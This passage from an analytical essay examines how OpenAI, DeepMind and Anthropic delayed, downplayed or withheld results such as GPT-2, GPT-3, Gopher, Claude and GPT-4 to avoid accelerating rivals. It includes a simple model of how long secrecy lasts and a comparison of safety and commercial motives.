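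Evaluators could also reveal less to rivals than companies now publish. If companies agreed on a limit, each would need to know only that the others had not crossed it. An evaluator could confirm this without revealing how close each company was, much as ARC Evals reported, without ranking the models, that at least one agent had completed a task. The evaluator would have to inspect unreleased models too, and every participant would have to trust it.

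But confidential reporting does not answer Kokotajlo's objection. He expected the leaders of a secret AGI project to tell the White House, because a president who learned of it only when someone exposed it might shut it down, while one who had agreed to keep the secret might treat the whistleblower as a traitor. Confidential reporting also does not let thousands of outside researchers examine the models, as he wanted, or let voters judge whether officials are reacting sensibly. Both require the public to know roughly what the systems can do, and competitors will find out at the same time.

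## Does keeping quiet work?

A developer that fears speeding up its rivals can delay announcing a result, play it down or say nothing. Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic tried all three. They often kept a result quiet for some months, but OpenAI could not keep a popular product quiet.

### GPT-2 and the appeal of a secret

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 with a paper and a blog post, but released only a small version with 117 million parameters. It held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. In May it said it would publish larger versions one at a time and look for misuse after each, an approach it called staged release.

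OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as a precaution against misuse, but it publicized what the model could do. Its blog post included a story GPT-2 had written about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Some OpenAI staff also wanted people to notice the precaution. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, told him that withholding the model was partly a symbolic act, intended to start changing how researchers published before the stakes rose. Cameron and his colleagues wanted to frame the subject before Google, which that January had listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar design.

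The secrecy attracted Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate in Germany. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a myth, "something magical, something scary", and that this made copying it exciting. He thought the secrecy would put off established researchers, but he saw himself as a hacker, and hackers find forbidden things more enticing. He spent about 200 hours on the project, using OpenAI's published code and about $43,000 worth of free computing from Google. In June 2019 he announced that he had reproduced the largest model and would release it unless somebody changed his mind.

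Jack Clark, who then ran OpenAI's policy team, first tried to dissuade Leahy by explaining how propagandists might use such a model, citing Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took this seriously but still leaned towards release. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, who told him that releasing this model would probably do little harm but was concerned about the precedent. Later systems could be far more dangerous, and Shlegeris wanted AI researchers to get used to the idea that a laboratory may take its time over a release. Leahy changed his mind at once, because he did not want to become famous as the first person to break that norm. His copy also turned out to be much worse than the original.

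GPT-2's fame helped other imitators get resources. Google's cloud computing team gave several of them free computing, and one recipient thought this was because "GPT-2 was really good marketing for their TPUs", Google's own AI chips. He and another graduate student at Brown University used free computing with a list price of $500,000, most of which he said they had wasted, and released a copy of the full model in August 2019. The Google team had asked them to release it quietly. The software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September, and OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. Cameron admitted that the copies had influenced OpenAI's decision. Shevlane estimates that the staged release kept a comparable model from malicious users for four to seven months.

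Shlegeris's norm did influence some developers. AI21 Labs and Hugging Face built models similar to GPT-2 but followed OpenAI's release timetable, and NVIDIA and Microsoft didn't release the larger models they trained next. However, the norm applied only to releasing models. NVIDIA and Microsoft both advertised their models' size in the titles of their announcements, and NVIDIA published its training code because it wanted customers to train large models on its chips. A rival deciding whether to scale up could learn nearly as much from those titles as from the models themselves.

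### A dull paper and a popular product

OpenAI did try to avoid attention with GPT-3 by delaying its paper. Cottier's best guess is that the model finished training in October 2019 and that staff needed about three months to test it and write the paper, which would mean they could have published four months sooner. Cameron confirmed that the delay was partly due to OpenAI's worries about AGI, though he thought a few months "doesn't really count". The wait was tense because another laboratory might have published first.

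The staff then released what Cameron called "a really big, dull paper". They filled it with graphs, discussed the model's weaknesses at length, and gave little prominence to samples of its writing, which were the easiest way for a non-specialist to see what it could do. A researcher at DeepMind could still learn everything from the graphs, but a finance director might not notice the paper, and directors were the people an attention hazard was most likely to influence.

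The GPT-3 paper escaped wide notice for about seven weeks. OpenAI had built the API in early 2020 as an internal tool, so that more of its staff could experiment with GPT-3, and soon saw that it might sell. When outside developers got access that summer, they posted the demonstrations that the paper had played down. Shevlane found that China had the highest share of Google searches for GPT-3 of any country in 2020, although Google has so few users there that they may not be typical.

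The API worked much better as a precaution against misuse. By February 2022, 21 months after the paper, nobody had published an open model of GPT-3's size. Shevlane attributes this mostly to the cost and difficulty of training one.

Leahy was by then trying to do so as a leading member of EleutherAI. He did not want to bring AGI closer, and he blamed OpenAI for making scaling respectable. But he wanted researchers with little money to be able to study how such models work, because he expected later ones to be dangerous. These positions are compatible if the harm from the news had already happened, since leading laboratories learn very little from an open copy of an old model. Cottier came to a similar view of the open models that eventually appeared. Google and DeepMind had already built better models and did not seem to gain from the open ones.

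### Gopher and Claude

DeepMind kept quieter than OpenAI had. It trained Gopher in November and December 2020 and said nothing about it for a year. Cottier estimates that the paper could have come out nine months sooner, and thinks DeepMind waited partly to understand the possible harms. DeepMind published the paper with a study of the ethical and social risks of language models (DeepMind, 2021).

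Outsiders seem not to have suspected that DeepMind had trained Gopher. Both Gwern and Jones took the absence of rivals to GPT-3 as a sign that other laboratories did not believe in scaling. If DeepMind had published in March 2021, it would have been the first other laboratory to confirm publicly that OpenAI's result could be repeated. Naver did so in May, when it announced HyperCLOVA, so DeepMind's silence delayed that news by only about two months. The Gopher paper also described how DeepMind had trained the model, and withholding those details for nine months may have slowed others more. Cottier thinks the delays to both papers probably slowed the spread of models like GPT-3 significantly, but he doesn't say by how much.

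Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* reports that in the summer of 2022 the company had about 50 employees and had just trained Claude, a chatbot far more powerful than anything its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had seen. Amodei knew that releasing it could make the company rich and famous, but he decided against it. On a podcast in February 2026, according to NDTV, he said Anthropic had feared that a release "would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely.

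OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic's restraint could therefore have delayed the public rush into chatbots by at most about six months. The delay may have been much shorter, because a chatbot from a little-known start-up might not have caused the same excitement.

Amodei gave this account more than three years later, when a reputation for restraint was valuable to Anthropic. A company of 50 people may also have had practical reasons not to launch a product for millions of users. But by waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to be first in what became an enormous market, which makes the safety explanation more believable.

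### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

While Anthropic was holding Claude back, OpenAI also had an unreleased model, GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and launched in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's dangers and the company's precautions, contains the fullest published attempt to predict how a launch would affect rivals. OpenAI used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger of a race that lowers safety standards, the spread of bad norms, and shorter AI timelines. It cited this risk as one reason it spent six months on safety work before the launch.

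OpenAI asked people with good records in forecasting competitions how changes to GPT-4's launch date, its publicity and the way it was sold would affect concrete signs of acceleration. The forecasters expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited a further six months, or if it publicised GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. A separate study concluded that GPT-4 would affect other countries mainly by increasing demand there for competing products. If so, a launch can speed up foreign rivals by raising demand for their products, even if their engineers learn nothing from it.

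OpenAI did not publish the size of the predicted effects or say which signs of acceleration it had asked about. The predicted slowdown from waiting six more months could have been five months or a week. Even with the numbers, nobody could have checked most of the forecasts, because OpenAI could launch GPT-4 only once and the other plans were never tried. A record of accurate predictions about actual events is weaker evidence of skill at predicting what would have happened under different plans. OpenAI called the method experimental.

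OpenAI was less hopeful than its forecasters about quiet publicity. The GPT-4 system card says recent launches had shown that a quiet approach can have limited effect, "in particular when novel accessible capabilities are concerned". It does not name the launches, but ChatGPT fits the description. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT in November 2022 as a low-key research preview, running on GPT-3.5, a weaker model that developers could already use. ChatGPT set off what Gwern calls a Sputnik moment while OpenAI was still keeping GPT-4, its best model, private, partly to avoid a race.

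OpenAI then launched GPT-4 without waiting the further six months. It released the model through ChatGPT and worked with other companies that had already built products on it. It did not explain why it had turned down the longer delay. One possible reason is that executives elsewhere had already been reacting to ChatGPT for months, so hiding GPT-4 until September would have slowed them less than the same delay a year earlier.

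### How long can a secret last?

Rivals can learn about a result from sources other than the developer. Staff who change jobs take what they know with them, and Geoffrey Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind in the same month that Cottier guesses GPT-3 finished training. Journalists can also reveal a project early. In early 2020, one described a secret OpenAI project to train a system on images and text, 11 months before the company announced the first version of DALL-E, its image generator. Cottier suspects that researchers at different laboratories also share such news with each other.

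Another developer may also publish first, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT while Anthropic was holding back Claude. Fear of this can make a cautious developer hurry. A laboratory that wants to set an example of responsible publication has to be early, because nobody will notice the example if the result is already old. Cottier thought OpenAI might have published GPT-3 and the scaling laws sooner than it needed to in order to set such an example. He wanted developers to question more often whether they were really in a race to publish.

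A simple calculation shows how much time silence can gain. Suppose that at the end of each month there is a fixed chance, p, that rivals learn of the result in some other way. If a developer plans to stay silent for D months, the secret will last on average

[1 − (1 − p)^D] / p months.

| Planned silence | 10% chance a month | 17% chance a month | 30% chance a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
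| 12 months | 7.2 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| For ever | 10.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |

The middle column uses a one-in-six chance of exposure, which roughly matches Cottier's estimate that another developer would have produced something like GPT-3 in about six months. On that assumption, a four-month delay keeps most of its value, while permanent silence gains only six months. The chance of exposure in 2020 was probably higher, because Cottier's estimate assumes that OpenAI had also kept its scaling laws secret and leaves out leaks.

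The table shows how long rivals take to learn of a capability, which is the most that silence can delay them. The delay would be shorter for a rival that lacked the chips to act on the news right away.

When several laboratories are at a similar stage, a short delay before announcing is better than a long one, because the later months of silence are less likely to slow anyone down. Delay is hardest for the developer with the most to gain from a launch, because it loses sales every month it waits.

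### What silence gives away

Bostrom argued that clumsy suppression can backfire because an adversary who discovers that somebody is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more effort into exploring it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Leahy was similarly attracted to GPT-2 more by the mystery than by the model.

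Keeping quiet can itself attract attention. American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission to keep their results from an enemy. Georgy Flyorov noticed the missing papers, concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it in 1942.

He learned nothing from it about how to build a bomb, or whether one would work. The effect of his letter is also uncertain, since Soviet intelligence already had the secret British report.

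Flyorov could draw his conclusion because physicists had been publishing a great deal about fission. Suppose he began by thinking there was a 20 per cent chance of a secret programme, which would certainly stop the papers. If there was no programme, the chance of six months without papers was only 5 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the silence raises his estimate to 83 per cent:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83

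The same silence would raise the probability only to 26 per cent in a slow field, where six months without news had a 70 per cent chance of happening anyway.

DeepMind's silence about Gopher gave away little. Few people expected the company to publish a rival to GPT-3 in 2021, so the lack of a paper went unnoticed. OpenAI instead announced that it had a model, GPT-2, that was too dangerous to release.

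Routine secrecy makes a particular secret harder to spot. MIRI kept most of its results private by default, so an outsider could infer nothing about a finding from the lack of a paper. A laboratory that publishes everything except its dangerous results draws attention to those results. In 2022 Cottier estimated a 70 per cent chance that the three leading developers of language models would become more closed, and OpenAI soon moved in that direction with its report on GPT-4. Rivals can now infer less from a missing paper than they could have in 2019. They may watch for other signs instead, such as a large order for chips or a group of well-known researchers who all stop publishing.

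### Safety or commercial secrecy?

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, Leahy first thought that a big organisation was hoarding information out of greed. Many people suspected the same about GPT-4. OpenAI refused to describe how it had built the model or what data it had used, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". *OpenAI*, a transparency assessment by Stanford University's research centre CRFM, quotes this statement to explain why the company scored zero on one question about its data. Both reasons could be sincere, but the same policy served both, so the statement doesn't show which mattered more.

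There are general reasons to be sceptical of keeping quiet. Bostrom noted that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and he quoted Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that insiders may owe their power to their access to secrets. Cottier added that a company may also keep its capabilities quiet to avoid attracting regulation.

A public warning about danger can also work as advertising. Shevlane points out that a powerful new ability usually brings its inventor both credit and blame, so other researchers hear a claim about risk as a boast. Academics already resented how well companies marketed their own papers, and some dismissed the caution over GPT-2 as more marketing.

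People inside a company may see its motives differently. Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer, told Cottier that ethical concerns were the most important reason Google had not released its language model LaMDA. Turc admitted that this could sound like public relations but thought the managers were genuinely worried. Brin later recalled that Google feared its chatbots would say foolish things, which could be either a moral concern or a commercial one.

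Outsiders can learn more about why a company keeps quiet by looking at what it hides. A company that wants to protect trade secrets will publicize its results, because customers need to hear about them, and hide its method. A company that fears drawing rivals' attention should be most careful about the results. If a company is mainly worried about misuse, restricting access to the model makes the most sense.

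| Model | Result | Method | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Announced prominently | Mostly published | Full version withheld for nine months |
| GPT-3 | Delayed by about four months, then sold as a product | Mostly published | Kept on OpenAI's computers |
| Gopher | Kept quiet for a year | Published with the result | Not released |
| GPT-4 | Launched as a product after about seven months | Withheld | Kept on OpenAI's computers |

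The way OpenAI released GPT-2 fits a fear of misuse. DeepMind's handling of Gopher fits a fear of attention better than it fits commercial secrecy, because DeepMind hid the result and later published much of the method, although slow internal review could also explain this. The launches of GPT-4 and o1 look most like attempts to protect trade secrets. But a developer could also hide its method because it fears that less careful rivals will copy it, so the pattern is only suggestive.

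A company could make its motives clearer by giving outsiders confidential access. If it is hiding information from rivals for safety, it loses little by showing the same information to independent researchers who agree not to pass it on. OpenAI did this on a small scale with GPT-2, licensing the larger versions to four research groups. Rowan Zellers, who helped build a similar model, thought this was far too restrictive because researchers need access to a model to develop defences against it. He gave his own largest model to researchers who emailed him, though he checked little more than whether their names appeared in a Google search.

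OpenAI gave ARC Evals early access to several versions of GPT-4, which suggests it cared about more than trade secrets. But ARC Evals could not train the model further for its tests and did not see the final version before launch.
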